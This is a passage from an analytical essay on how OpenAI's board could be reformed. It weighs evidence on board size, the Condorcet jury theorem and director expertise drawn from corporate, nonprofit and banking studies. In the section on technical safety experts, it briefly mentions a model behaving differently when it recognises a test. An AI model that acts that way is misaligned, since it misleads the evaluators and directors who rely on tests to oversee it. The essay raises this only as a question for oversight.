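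Fan and Nguyen report that when OpenAI's employees threatened to resign during the crisis, their letter also asked for two lead independent directors and named Taylor and Will Hurd, a former director, for the roles. A lead independent director is an outsider who speaks for the other outside directors and can run meetings without the executives. This would have addressed a real fault, because OpenAI's chair, Brockman, was also its president. But the employees were choosing people to supervise executives they wanted back, which was a questionable way to make the board independent.

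### What each proposal would repair

Most of these changes would help the board hold the chief executive accountable, but few would make directors more accountable to anyone else. Altman said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he would like OpenAI's directors to answer to the world as a whole, as far as practical, but none of the recruitment criteria he listed would bring this about.

The proposers also rarely said what would count as success. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the nonprofit's board in September 2026, offers a useful standard in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). He writes that the world should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. Adding directors would not meet this standard. The tests in the table concern what a board does, though outsiders could check some of them only if the board published more than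 it does now.

| Proposal | Failure it addresses | Intended mechanism | To whom the board becomes more accountable | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More directors (Lenkov, Yoler) | Four people dismissed Altman without testing the evidence | More people raise objections before a vote | Nobody outside; directors answer more to one another | Directors challenge major proposals and sometimes change them |
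| Recruitment in slates (Taylor, Altman) | Three seats stayed empty in 2023 | The board agrees on several complementary candidates at once | Nobody new | Vacancies are short and no essential skill is missing |
| Commercial experience (Glass Lewis, INSEAD Knowledge) | Directors misjudged employees and Microsoft | Directors foresee how staff, partners and investors will react | Informally, investors and employees | The board can make an unpopular decision and keep to it |
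| Legal, cybersecurity and governance experience (Lenkov) | The inquiry was hasty and the explanation thin | Directors insist on proper procedure | Regulators and courts, if better records result | The board investigates before acting and can publish its reasons |
| Expertise in AI and its safety (Lau, Fan and Nguyen) | Directors relied on executives' accounts of safety | Directors question technical claims themselves | Nobody new, unless the experts publish their findings | Directors find problems that executives had not reported |
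| More disciplines and countries (Chavez, Firth-Butterfield) | Directors had a narrow view of whom AI affects | Directors raise moral, political and foreign concerns | The public, if the board publishes its selection criteria | Outsiders can check appointments against those criteria |
| Lead independent directors (OpenAI's employees) | The chair was an executive | An outsider leads the other outside directors | Employees, who named the candidates | Outside directors regularly meet without executives |
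| Fewer executives and founders (INSEAD Knowledge) | Executives helped to supervise themselves | Outsiders judge executives' work | Nobody new; executives answer more to the board | The board stays well informed without executives' votes |
| A seat for the chief executive (Altman's remark) | Directors and the chief executive had lost touch | He hears objections directly and shares information | Nobody; it may weaken his accountability to the board | Directors learn of major releases early and can still overrule him |

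### Where the proposals conflict

The sharpest conflict is between commercial experience and independence from commercial interests. People who understand investors and large partners have usually spent their careers working for them. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reports that in July 2026, while considering a stock-market listing, OpenAI appointed the chief executives of two banks to its boards, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY. Both presumably know far more about capital markets than the directors of 2023 did. Neither has to favour investors, but a director who has spent decades serving shareholders may find it harder to tell them that the mission comes first. Christiano's appointment two months later added safety expertise. A board can include both kinds of director, but the safety specialists can then be outvoted on every decision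 unless they have some power of their own, such as a committee's right to halt a release.

The independence of safety experts is also a problem, because many of them work for AI developers. Of the 51 people who answered the 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues, 25 worked at companies trying to build AGI. Fan and Nguyen propose drawing committee members partly from AI labs, and suggest that the National Venture Capital Association, the investors' trade body, keep a public list of candidates. A researcher from a rival lab could pass the usual test of independence by having no job at the company and no financial stake in it, but still have a reason to want the company's next model delayed. Requiring a larger board to include more safety experts would make suitable people harder to find.

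Experienced directors are more likely to command executives' respect, but they tend to have other demanding jobs, which leave them less time for the board. Vélez and Vince, for example, each run a large bank. Schuett and colleagues observe in their paper on ethics boards that members who give more time can examine complicated cases more closely, but that few qualified people will work full-time.

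Lenkov wanted directors who would bring counterarguments, but she also told MacLellan that the board must present a united front and declare its "unequivocal support" for Altman. These recommendations are compatible if directors argue in private and agree in public, which is normal practice. But the advice was awkward in November 2023, because two of the three directors were about to oversee an inquiry into Altman's conduct.

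## Do larger boards oversee better?

Research on companies provides little evidence that larger boards oversee better. Companies with large boards tend to be worth somewhat less than similar companies with small ones, and when German law forced some companies to enlarge their boards, their profits fell. Research on nonprofits is more favorable to large boards, mainly because nonprofit directors help to raise money. None of these studies measures how well a board oversees a dangerous technology, so for a developer like OpenAI, the reasons for the results matter at least as much as the results.

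### What extra directors add and what they cost

A larger board has more knowledge and time, and can divide its work more easily. A board that wants three-member committees for safety, finance and appointments has nine seats to fill. With five outside directors, nearly all would have to sit on two committees, while eleven could fill every seat without anyone serving twice. A nonprofit-controlled developer needs these advantages more than most companies do, because its directors have to oversee safety and a charitable purpose as well as the accounts.

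A larger board is also harder for a small group to control, whether that group is hasty or well informed. The four directors who dismissed Altman would have needed two more votes for a majority on a board of eleven.

In *Does Board Size Matter?*, Jenter, Schmid and Urban (2023) give free-riding and poor coordination as the usual explanations for the costs of larger boards. A director on a large board can skip a long safety report and hope that somebody else has read it, whereas on a board of four the other three would probably notice. Directors on larger boards also have less time to speak. In a three-hour meeting, five directors have 36 minutes each, and eleven have about 16. Jenter and colleagues add that a company that needs more directors may have to accept weaker ones.

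A chief executive may find a large board easier to dominate, which is the drawback most relevant to OpenAI. *Larger Board Size and Decreasing Firm Value in Small Firms* (Eisenberg, Sundgren and Wells, 1998) attributes this argument to the economist Michael Jensen, who thought directors on larger boards discuss managers' performance less candidly. A director with doubts has to sound out more colleagues, any of whom might pass those doubts on to the chief executive.

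### A worked example: the Condorcet jury theorem

The Condorcet jury theorem gives the clearest argument for larger groups. Suppose a board has to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a model is safe to release, and each director is more likely to be right than wrong. If the directors judge independently and the majority decides, a larger board is more likely to reach the right answer, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the number of directors grows.

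Take directors who are each right 60% of the time. A board of five decides correctly if three, four or five of them are right:

- exactly three right: 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² = 34.6%
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 = 25.9%
- all five right: 0.6⁵ = 7.8%

The total is about 68%. The same calculation for a board of eleven, where at least six must be right, gives about 75%. Six more directors add about seven percentage points, which would be well worth having for a decision about a dangerous model.

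However, the gain depends on independence, and directors of the same company are rarely independent in this sense. Suppose that on half of all questions every director relies on the same briefing from the chief executive, and that the briefing is right 60% of the time. On those questions the directors all give the same answer, so the board is right 60% of the time whatever its size. Over all questions, the board of five is now right about 64% of the time and the board of eleven about 68%, so the gain has halved. If the directors rely on the briefing for every question, the gain disappears.

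Shared loyalties can do more damage than shared information. Suppose that four of the eleven directors always vote with the chief executive, whose judgement is also right 60% of the time, and the other seven judge for themselves. The board is then right about 65% of the time, less often than a board of five independent directors. A chief executive who has a say in choosing new directors could therefore make the board larger but less reliable.

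The theorem also implies that larger boards do worse when each director is more likely to be wrong than right. If the board's evidence is so misleading that each director is right only 40% of the time, a board of five decides correctly in 32% of cases and a board of eleven in only 25%. This is a plausible danger when executives prepare the evidence.

Better directors can matter more than additional ones. Five directors who are each right 65% of the time reach the correct decision 76% of the time, slightly more often than eleven who are each right 60% of the time. If a board of five directors who are each right 60% of the time added six more, and average accuracy fell to 57%, the board of eleven would do no better than the original five.

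The example probably somewhat understates how well large boards oversee, because it leaves out discussion. Directors talk before they vote, and one who notices a gap in the evidence, such as the lack of interviews behind Sutskever's 2023 memo, can change the others' minds.

### What studies of companies find

The best-known evidence is from *Higher market valuation of companies with a small board of directors* (1996), by David Yermack, a finance professor at New York University. He studied data on 452 large US industrial corporations from 1984 to 1991 and measured their value by Tobin's Q, which is roughly a company's market value divided by the value of its assets. Companies with smaller boards had a higher Q, even after he controlled for company size, industry, growth opportunities, insider share ownership and other governance features.

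OpenAI's board had between three and nine members in 2023, so it matters whether the effect of adding directors depends on the board's starting size. Yermack (1994), in *The Superior Performance of Companies with Small Boards of Directors*, a working paper on 792 public corporations, found that company value declined as boards grew from four to ten directors and then levelled off. Eisenberg and colleagues report that Yermack's 1996 paper found no consistent pattern below six. If the relationship were causal, most of the harm would come from growth between about six and ten directors, roughly the range in which critics wanted OpenAI's board to grow. But the result depends partly on how performance is measured, since a later study by Bhagat and Black found the same negative correlation with Yermack's measure but not with others.

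Eisenberg and colleagues looked for the effect in much smaller companies, using a sample of 879 Finnish firms, 94 of them bankrupt. The median board had three directors, and median assets were about $800,000. Few of the firms had traded shares, so the researchers compared each firm's return on assets (profit as a share of what it owns) with the median for its industry. Firms with larger boards tended to be less profitable, even within the range of two to six members. The correlation was about −0.17, so board size alone would account for only about 3% of the variation in this measure.

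In firms as small as those in the Finnish study, the managers presumably own the business, so the directors have little need to restrain a hired chief executive. Weak oversight is therefore a less likely explanation for the link between larger boards and lower profits. Poor coordination may be part of the reason, or the extra director may be a cautious banker, as the paper suggests. But the managers' likely ownership also means the study provides little evidence about oversight. It also covers few large boards, since only 56 of the firms had seven or more directors.

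### Does a large board cause poor results, or follow from them?

A correlation between large boards and poor results could arise because struggling companies appoint extra directors to help them recover. This reverse causation would make a large board look harmful even if the new directors were doing some good.

Eisenberg and colleagues tested for reverse causation by going back two years in the records of 423 of their firms. Firms with poor earlier returns had replaced more directors, but their boards had not grown overall. Yermack also concluded that board size influences firm value rather than the reverse. These tests make reverse causation less likely, but they cannot rule out that a third factor makes boards large and profits low.

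The most obvious such factor is complexity. A company with many businesses may need more advice, and therefore more directors, and may also be worth less for reasons unrelated to its board. In *Boards*, Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2008) split US firms into simple and complex. Tobin's Q fell as boards grew in simple firms but rose in complex firms, and the number of outside directors drove the relationship. Their results also supported having more insiders at research-intensive firms. Their paper is the best statistical support for enlarging the board of an AI developer, which is surely a complex firm. But it compares companies that chose their own boards, and the better-run complex firms may have found it easier to attract directors.

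More recent work suggests that the kind of complexity matters. Tim Loughran, Bill McDonald and Jun Yang of the University of Notre Dame studied more than 75,000 annual observations of US-listed firms from 1995 to 2022, and summarise the results in *Board Size and Firm Complexity* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025). They measured complexity by how often 53 words, such as "lawsuit" and "derivatives", appeared in a firm's annual report. Larger boards were associated with a lower Tobin's Q on average and in firms with complex finances, but with a higher Tobin's Q in firms with complex accounting, hedging or organisational form. They think that complicated finances call for close monitoring by a small group, while the other kinds of complexity call for wide advice.

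OpenAI would score highly on several of these because it has an unusual organisation with two boards, operations in many countries, a recent history of litigation and an enormous need for capital. The study therefore supports both a larger board and a smaller one for OpenAI. None of the study's six categories covers the difficulty of judging whether a new technology is safe, which is the complexity that matters most here. Word counts in annual reports are also an indirect measure of how hard a company is to run.

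### The German experiment

Jenter and colleagues offer the strongest causal evidence because they study German companies, many of which have a minimum board size set by law. A large German company has a management board, which runs it, and a supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. Since 1976, the supervisory board has needed at least 12 members if the company has between 2,000 and 10,000 employees in Germany, and at least 16 if the company has more than 10,000. A company with 10,100 employees is probably much like one with 9,900, except that its legal minimum is four directors higher.

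The study compared 67 companies on either side of that threshold, with 454 annual observations between 1987 and 2016. Return on assets was between 2.3 and 3.5 percentage points lower just above the threshold, depending on the sample and the controls. Among listed companies, Tobin's Q was lower by about 0.2, against an average of 1.35. The researchers repeated the comparison at eight other employee numbers where the legal minimum board size does not change, and found no significant fall in profitability at any of them. Return on assets also fell by 1.3 to 2 percentage points more at 38 companies that had to enlarge their boards most when the law came in than at 38 companies that faced a smaller increase.

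The researchers found no cluster of companies just below 10,000 employees, which would have suggested that managers were limiting their workforce to avoid a larger board. They also found no sign that companies below the line had moved jobs abroad, though they could not rule this out. The small sample is a bigger problem. The comparison also understates what a large board does to a company that would not have chosen one, because about 40% of the companies below the line already had 16 or more directors by choice. When the researchers tried to correct for this, they estimated a fall of about five to six points, which they advise readers to treat cautiously.

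The poorer results may also come partly from who joined the boards rather than from their size. Employees elect half the members of these supervisory boards, and of the four extra directors, two represent shareholders and two work for the company. The researchers found weak signs that the new directors were busier and less experienced.

Two of the findings measure oversight more directly than profit does. German supervisory boards usually have to approve major acquisitions, and when companies above the line announced one, their shares did 1.5 to 3.2 points worse over five days than those of companies below it. This suggests that the larger boards were worse at stopping or improving bad proposals, a task OpenAI's directors also face with a risky model. But the larger boards were no slower to replace chief executives and did not pay them more. This is evidence against Jensen's fear that a chief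 executive can dominate a large board, although the samples were small. In a working paper, Yermack had found tentative signs that chief executives' pay gave them stronger incentives when boards were small, so the question remains open.

The German study is a good reason not to force a board to grow from 12 to 16 directors. It is much weaker evidence against going from six to ten, because adding four directors may not do the same harm at every size. The study also left out nonprofits, and the law exempts companies with mainly charitable or scientific purposes.

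### Do larger boards make fewer extreme decisions?

Other research measures how much a company's results vary. Cheng (2008), in *Board size and the variability of corporate performance*, found that companies with larger boards had steadier share returns, profits and market values. They also spent less on research and development and made fewer acquisitions and restructurings. The likely reason is that a larger group has to compromise, so bold proposals, good or bad, are less likely to pass. As with most of this work, the causation might run the other way, because stable old companies may have accumulated more directors.

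This caution can help or hurt ordinary shareholders, since bold projects sometimes earn large returns. An AI developer with a mission to avoid catastrophe gives more weight to bad outcomes, so a board that tends to reject gambles might suit it better than it suits most companies. Eisenberg and colleagues describe a related motive for avoiding risk. Outside directors usually own few shares, so they gain little from a successful gamble but lose reputation if the company fails.

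A larger board's reluctance to make bold decisions could make it safer or less safe, depending on what happens when the directors do nothing. If the directors have to vote for the release of a powerful model, a large board may hesitate to approve it. But if executives ordinarily decide on releases and the directors can only step in to stop one, a large board may hesitate to step in, and may be even more reluctant to dismiss a chief executive, which is a bolder decision.

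### Why nonprofits have larger boards

Nonprofits generally have larger boards than companies do. *Who sits at the boardroom table?*, by the recruitment firm Russell Reynolds Associates, found an average of 30 members at leading US nonprofits and 11 at Fortune 500 companies. The fact that so many nonprofits keep large boards is some evidence that such boards are less harmful than the corporate studies suggest.

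The main explanation is that a nonprofit's directors bring in resources. *Nonprofit Boards* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2011), by Rajesh Aggarwal, Mark Evans and Dhananjay Nanda, describes a board seat as an exchange. The new director contributes something valuable, such as money or contacts, and gets some control, which he or she may use to pursue a personal objective. The nonprofit grants the seat only if it gains more from the contribution than it loses by accommodating that objective. On this account, each additional director may bring the organisation more resources but also divert it towards another objective.

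As this theory predicts, Aggarwal, Evans and Nanda (2012), in *Nonprofit boards*, found that nonprofits with more programmes had larger boards. Larger boards went with better overall performance, meaning raising and spending funds, but with weaker links between managers' pay and results. The result is a correlation, and the causation could plausibly run the other way, because a nonprofit that raises plenty of money can start more programmes and more easily attract wealthy directors. The weaker link between pay and results may also be a warning about accountability, because a manager who answers to directors with many different aims is harder to judge by any single aim.

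Katherine O'Regan and Sharon Oster's 2005 study of individual directors used survey data from 400 nonprofits in New York City. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *building a better board* reports that members of larger boards were more likely to give money. O'Regan and Oster suggest that giving is more enjoyable when more people know of it, or that larger boards include more people chosen for their wealth. This doesn't show that larger boards oversee better, and giving may even displace oversight. In *Does the Structure and Composition of the Board Matter?*, O'Regan and Oster found some evidence that nonprofit executives use their power to steer directors towards fundraising and away from monitoring. Directors spent more time monitoring where the executive had less power over the board, but that finding concerns the board's independence rather than its size.

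A larger survey found no relationship between the size of a board and either its members' engagement or its performance, according to Nonprofit Quarterly. The Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, surveyed more than 5,100 organisations in 2005 for *Nonprofit Governance*, which it describes as the first nationally representative study of the subject. Francie Ostrower led the work. Her finding is arguably the most relevant nonprofit result, because it concerns the board's own work and not the organisation's income. But such surveys mostly cover organisations far smaller and simpler than OpenAI, and they rely on what nonprofits report about themselves.

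The fundraising argument hardly applies to the OpenAI Foundation, because its stake in the company means it does not need directors who donate or know donors. OpenAI therefore lacks the strongest reason for a nonprofit to have 30 directors, and a board that large would still have the difficulty of accommodating its members' different aims.

### Why money is a poor measure of safety oversight

Nearly all of this research measures boards by financial performance, which is reasonable if directors work for shareholders but can be misleading for a board with a safety mission. If OpenAI's directors delayed a profitable model for six months because its test results were worrying, the company would probably lose revenue and its shares might fall. A study based on Tobin's Q would count that as a failure of governance, even if the mission required the delay.

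Share prices also leave out much of the harm a company can cause. Investors care about damage the company will have to pay for, through lawsuits, fines or lost customers. A disaster could cost the public far more than the company is worth, but shareholders can lose no more than their investment. A company could therefore become more valuable by taking risks that fall mostly on other people.

The nonprofit measures have a similar flaw. If the OpenAI Foundation's shares rose in value because the company had skipped a safety review, the Foundation could spend more on charitable programmes. A researcher who measured the Foundation's board by its grants would then record an improvement.

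Even a direct count of disasters would be a poor measure of oversight, because the worst ones are rare. If careless oversight left a developer with a 2% chance of catastrophe each year and careful oversight cut this to 1%, about 82% of carelessly overseen developers and 90% of carefully overseen ones would go ten years without a catastrophe. With only a handful of leading AI developers, nobody could tell from those records which boards had been careful.

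Measures of what directors do, such as how often they change or reject an executive's proposal, would be more useful. O'Regan and Oster's data on the time directors spend monitoring come closer to this, as does the German work on acquisitions and the replacement of chief executives. Similar data about AI developers would be hard to get, since boards rarely publish their disagreements. They would also be hard to interpret, because a board that rejects nothing may be negligent, or its executives may have learned to bring it only sound proposals.

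### What carries over to an AI developer

The findings about group behaviour probably apply to nonprofit-controlled developers better than the estimates of profit do. Directors of these developers can free-ride, run out of time or defer to a persuasive chief executive as easily as any others, and they may do so more because they have no shareholders to complain. The profit estimates do not transfer, because a fall of two or three points in return on assets does not measure how much more often a larger board would approve an unsafe model.

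The benefits of size depend more on the particular developer. OpenAI's directors have to understand AI, law, finance and public policy, and few people know all four, so a board of three or four would almost certainly lack important expertise. Coles and colleagues' results for complex firms are consistent with this, and the need for committees is another reason for a larger board. The case for adding directors becomes much weaker beyond perhaps ten members, because new directors would mostly repeat skills the board already has, while coordination would keep getting harder. The studies do not establish an exact limit, but US companies seem to have reached a similar view on their own. According to research that Jenter and colleagues cite, the average board of a US public company has shrunk from 11 members to 9 since the 1950s, although the companies have grown much larger.

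A developer can also get some of the advantages of both small and large boards by giving real power to a small committee of a moderately large board. The committee can read technical evidence closely and meet at short notice, while the full board supplies its members and questions its conclusions. This works only if the committee can get information without going through the chief executive.

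## Does relevant experience make directors better overseers?

Directors who know a company's industry seem to catch more misreporting than other directors. In banking, though, boards with more financial experts took larger risks before the 2007–2008 crisis, and small banks were more likely to fail when bankers dominated the board. Critics who ask for "relevant experience" at an AI developer therefore need to specify which experience they mean and which task it should help with.

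### Four kinds of experience

People who have run or governed large companies know how chief executives get their way. They might notice that a major proposal arrives the night before the meeting, or that no executive except the chief executive ever speaks to the board. They might also foresee that a decision will make the staff revolt, which OpenAI's directors failed to do in 2023. But former chief executives may sympathise too readily with current ones, and many have spent their careers measuring success by growth.

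A director with a background in finance or audit would know to ask whether the chief executive has a stake in a supplier, and whether the revenue forecast assumes that a model is ready on a certain date. Some financial questions are also safety questions, because a company that has promised to buy more computing power than it can afford may be unable to delay an unsafe model. The drawback is that these directors tend to think of risk as the chance that investors lose money.

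Someone who has worked on technical AI safety can judge whether a test could have found the danger it was designed to find. Such a director might ask whether the testers had enough time, whether the model behaved differently when it recognised a test, or whether executives moved a threshold after they saw the results. Many people with these skills have worked at the leading developers, where it is common to believe that a careful developer should build powerful AI before a careless one does. They may share this belief, and a director who never questions it will find it hard to vote to stop development.

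Experience in nonprofits or public-interest work helps a director see when a charity is neglecting its purpose. Warning signs include a deal that enriches insiders at the charity's expense, or an annual report that lists money spent but not people helped. However, many nonprofit directors are used to giving money and supporting the executive. O'Regan and Oster found evidence that nonprofit executives steer directors away from monitoring, which suggests that this habit is common.

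Ordinary companies look mainly for directors with financial or industry knowledge. *Industry Expertise on Corporate Boards* (2012) cites a survey of S&P 500 companies in which 42% wanted new directors with financial expertise and 40% wanted expertise in their industry. Most research on directors' expertise concerns one of these two kinds.

### Industry experience and misreporting

Companies with more independent directors hardly perform better, even though these directors ought to oversee managers better than insiders do. Masulis, Ruzzier and colleagues (2012) call this a major puzzle in *Do Independent Expert Directors Matter?* and suggest that independence alone may not be enough. An independent director has good reason to challenge managers but may not know enough to do it.

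Wang, Xie and Zhu (2015), in *Industry Expertise of Independent Directors and Board Monitoring*, studied 445 S&P 500 companies between 2000 and 2007, excluding banks and utilities. They defined an industry expert as an independent director who had been a director or executive at another company in the same industry. About a quarter of independent directors qualified. The researchers thought these experts might be better monitors because they understand the business, or worse ones because they have friends in the industry and sympathise with its managers.

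The main measure was abnormal accruals, the accounting adjustments to profit that a company's circumstances do not explain. Large ones can suggest that managers are manipulating the figures. When the share of industry experts on the audit committee rose from none to two in five, abnormal accruals fell by about a quarter of their average. The chance that a company deliberately misreported its accounts in a given year fell by about 1.6 percentage points, from an average of 8.4%, though this result is statistically weaker. The share of experts on the whole board made no clear difference to accruals, presumably because the audit committee does the detailed work.

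Some kinds of industry experience helped more than others. In the tests of abnormal accruals, only experience from the previous ten years had a clear effect, and only if the director had been an executive. Experience in a finance or accounting job within the industry had about twice the effect of other industry experience. General financial expertise on the audit committee had no detectable effect once the researchers allowed for industry experience, perhaps because an accountant who does not know the business can miss odd figures. The researchers cite earlier studies that did find an effect.

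Companies choose their own directors, and honest managers may be more willing to invite experts. Wang and colleagues partly addressed this by following each company over time, which removes any lasting differences between companies. They also used the number of related businesses near a company's headquarters, which affects the supply of expert directors but is outside managers' control. The result held, but the number of nearby businesses only weakly predicted whether a board had experts, and the estimated effect on accruals became about five times as large. An increase of that size is a common sign that the technique is not working well. The study also defined industries broadly. Software companies share an industry code with advertising agencies, so a former advertising executive could count as an expert in software.

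The study also found that chief executives earned about a fifth less when every member of the pay committee had industry experience than when no member did. Across 762 acquisitions, it found that directors who knew the target's industry improved the results only when the company was buying outside its own industry. That suggests knowledge helps most when managers propose something the rest of the board does not understand, as with many decisions about AI models.

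The finding on dismissals is the most relevant to OpenAI, but it is weak. Of the companies' 282 changes of chief executive, 70 were dismissals. Low profits were a statistically significant predictor of dismissal only at companies whose boards had many industry experts. But the estimate for boards with few experts was nearly the same size, so the study gives little reason to think that experts are quicker to dismiss a failing chief executive.

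Knowledge of related industries can help too. In *Do Directors from Related Industries Help Bridge the Information Gap?*, Dass, Kini and colleagues (2014) found that directors from industries that supply a company or buy from it raised market value and profitability, especially at companies with severe information problems. This finding corrects for the fact that companies choose their directors. Share prices also rose when companies announced such appointments.

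An executive from a related industry, such as chip-making or cloud computing, would know whether an AI developer's plan for new data centres was realistic, but might also profit from it. Dass and colleagues cite such conflicts of interest, and the risk that secrets leak to rivals, as reasons many companies do without these directors. The benefit of having them may also come more from their advice than from their oversight. *Directors' Informational Role in Corporate Voluntary Disclosure* found that managers made more accurate forecasts when more directors came from related industries, even in settings where those directors were unlikely to monitor anyone.

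### Financial experts at banks

After the financial crisis, many reformers thought bank directors had not understood what their banks were doing. Wang and colleagues note that Citigroup reportedly had no independent director with extensive banking experience before its enormous mortgage losses. If ignorance was the problem, banks with more financial experts on their boards should have taken fewer bad risks.

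US banks with more financial experts among their independent directors seem to have taken more risk before the financial crisis, and they did much worse during it, according to Minton, Taillard and Williamson's *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (2014). An earlier version, *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking* (2010), covered between 193 and 322 institutions a year from 2003 to 2008, all with assets above $1 billion. A financial expert was someone who worked in finance, taught it or a related subject, or invested professionally. About a quarter of the independent directors were experts, and about a quarter of the institutions had none.

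In the 2010 version, large banks with more experts held less capital against losses. Banks with more experts had better share returns in 2006 and worse ones in 2007 and 2008. Once the researchers allowed for differences in property lending and funding, the link with worse returns disappeared for the full sample but remained for large banks.

The most likely explanation is that the experts served shareholders well. Governments insure deposits and usually rescue the largest banks, so shareholders keep the profits from risky lending while taxpayers bear part of the losses. A director who understands this and works for the shareholders has a reason to encourage risk. Minton and colleagues also report that the results are not explained by powerful chief executives choosing compliant experts. The experts may have understood the risks well and judged them worth taking. But banks that already wanted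 more risk may have recruited more experts, and the researchers acknowledge that such banks might have done even worse without them.

Shareholders' interests cannot be the whole explanation, because a similar pattern appears at banks owned by their members. *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking* (Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck, 2015) studied 200 German cooperative banks from 2004 to 2009. Banks with more financial expertise on the supervisory board took more risk and performed no better. The researchers suspect that the entrepreneurs on these boards were overconfident.

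*When experts become liabilities* (Almandoz and Tilcsik, 2016) found that US community banks were more likely to fail when a larger proportion of their directors had made their careers in banking. The study covered more than 1,300 banks over 17 years, according to IESE (2016), the business school where Almandoz worked. IESE accepts that a bank needs at least a couple of senior bankers on its board, so the danger lies in having too many. Almandoz contrasts a board that has five banking experts among its ten directors with one that has only two.

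Almandoz and Tilcsik argue that experts do harm when decisions are very uncertain, for example when a bank is growing fast or works in an unpredictable market. People trained in the same trade tend to watch the same indicators, and each may assume that another expert would object if something were wrong. A retired doctor on the board might ask why the bank lends so much to one property developer, and might not accept an answer that would satisfy a banker. Leading AI developers grow faster than almost any bank, and in a less predictable market. Filling an AI developer's board mostly with people from the AI industry might therefore be more dangerous than filling a bank's board mostly with bankers, although bank failures are only a rough proxy for AI accidents.

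### The Spanish savings banks

Spain's savings banks, the cajas, resembled nonprofit-controlled AI developers more closely than US banks do. They had no shareholders, and their formal purpose was to earn money for a nonprofit foundation. Their boards represented local governments, founders, depositors and employees. According to Santos (2014), they came to make up half of Spain's financial system. They lent heavily to property developers during the housing boom, and many of those loans later went bad.

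Cuñat and Garicano (2010), in *Did Good Cajas Extend Bad Loans?*, collected the career histories of the people who had chaired the cajas since 2001. Of the 45 most recent chairs, only about half had previous banking experience and a third had postgraduate education. In July 2009 the average caja had stopped receiving proper payment on about 4% of its loans. This share was about 1.2 percentage points lower at cajas whose chairs had banking experience, and about 1 point lower where they had postgraduate education. It was about 0.8 points higher where the chairs had held elected office, but that estimate is less certain.

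Two savings banks (cajas) in Andalusia had leaders with different training. An economist with a doctorate had run Unicaja since 1991, and 2.9% of its loans were bad. The last three chairs of CajaSur were Catholic priests trained in theology, and 7.8% of its loans were bad. Cuñat and Garicano warn that a few cases prove nothing statistically.

They also checked whether the cajas with inexperienced chairs had taken a reasonable risk and been unlucky. If so, those cajas should have earned more during the boom. In 2006 those cajas earned slightly less, although the difference was barely significant for banking experience. This is the reverse of the US pattern, where banks with more financial experts did better before the crisis and worse during it.

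However, the chairs also had important executive roles, by law or in practice, so the study is mainly evidence that people who help run a bank should know something about banking, and weaker evidence about outside directors. The main comparison also had data on bad loans for only 37 cajas, and a well-run caja may have found it easier to attract a qualified chair.

The makeup of the rest of the board seemed to matter less. Cajas with more politicians on their boards did not clearly make better or worse loans, though those whose founders appointed more of the directors had fewer bad loans. Cuñat and Garicano suggest that the boards may have been too weak to restrain executives for their membership to matter much. This suggests that giving board seats to representatives of the public may do little to protect a public mission.

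Weak oversight was also hard to see at the time. Santos points out that the cajas made most of the bad loans between 1998 and 2007, when the boom hid the problem and borrowers rarely defaulted. Years without a serious accident could hide weak oversight at an AI developer in the same way.

Cuñat and Garicano recommend that different people lead the bank and the foundation. They say the head of the bank should have advanced knowledge of banking, while the head of the foundation should represent society and need not be an expert. This would suit a foundation that only spends money, but the OpenAI Foundation also appoints the company's directors and can stop the release of a model, so some of its own directors have to understand the technology.

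### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement disappears once behaviour that harms shareholders is separated from behaviour that can benefit them. Misreporting harms shareholders, so a director who works for them will try to prevent it, and knowing the industry helps. Risky lending by a large bank can benefit shareholders, so the same director may encourage it. Expertise makes directors better at pursuing the aims they already have. If a financial expert joins an AI developer's board and remains loyal mainly to investors, that expertise could make the company better at taking profitable risks with other people's safety.

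The number of experts matters as well. The cajas did worse when the person at the top knew nothing about banking, and the US community banks did worse when too many directors were bankers. These findings are compatible because the first expert on a board can explain things that nobody else understands, while a fifth probably agrees with the other four and takes a seat from somebody who might have questioned what they all considered settled. The experts' judgements are then no longer independent, so the Condorcet jury theorem gives little reason to add more of them.

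Experts can also be on good terms with managers without being dishonest or careless, because they learned from the same teachers, use the same methods and have made the same compromises. *Expertise, Structure, and Reputation of Corporate Boards*, a theoretical paper, concludes that an expert board can leave shareholders worse off even when trying to serve them. It also finds that the best board is biased against the manager, especially when its members are highly expert. The model concerns shareholder value, but its logic seems to apply to safety. A developer would do well to appoint safety experts known for doubting companies' assurances, as long as they do not work for a rival.

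None of these studies tests expertise in AI safety. Industry expertise is the nearest equivalent, but accountants have agreed standards and can compare a company's figures with its competitors'. AI safety has few settled standards, and respected specialists may disagree about whether a test result is alarming. More encouragingly, Wang and colleagues found that industry experience reduced misreporting mainly in industries where companies are alike, and the leading AI developers build similar systems and worry about many of the same dangers.

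Aviation might be a better comparison than accounting, because its experts also try to prevent rare disasters. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Not to Organize In-House Experts* draws on a 15-month study of an aeronautical organisation other than Boeing, though it concerns employees, not directors. It argues that how a company organises its experts can bring out their knowledge or obscure it. A safety specialist on the board would probably achieve little if the company's safety researchers could not reach him or her.

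### The mix of directors at an AI developer

The evidence favours a board on which people from the AI industry are a minority but at least two directors have done technical safety work. A single specialist could be easy to ignore, or could be wrong without anyone noticing. According to the American Association for Physician Leadership's *Motivations and Thinking Style*, directors with highly specialised knowledge, including AI experts, sometimes stay silent outside their own field unless asked for their opinion. This is a plausible observation rather than a measured result. It would matter because many decisions that affect safety reach a board as questions about budgets, partnerships or release dates.

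A board also needs some knowledge in common. Adams, Akyol and Verwijmeren used the descriptions of directors' skills that US companies have had to publish since 2009, and found that companies performed better when their directors' skills overlapped more. This suggests that variety has drawbacks, though most critics of OpenAI's board wanted more of it. If only one director can read a safety evaluation and only one can read a balance sheet, the others have to trust what those directors tell them. Every director should probably learn enough about AI to follow an argument between the specialists.

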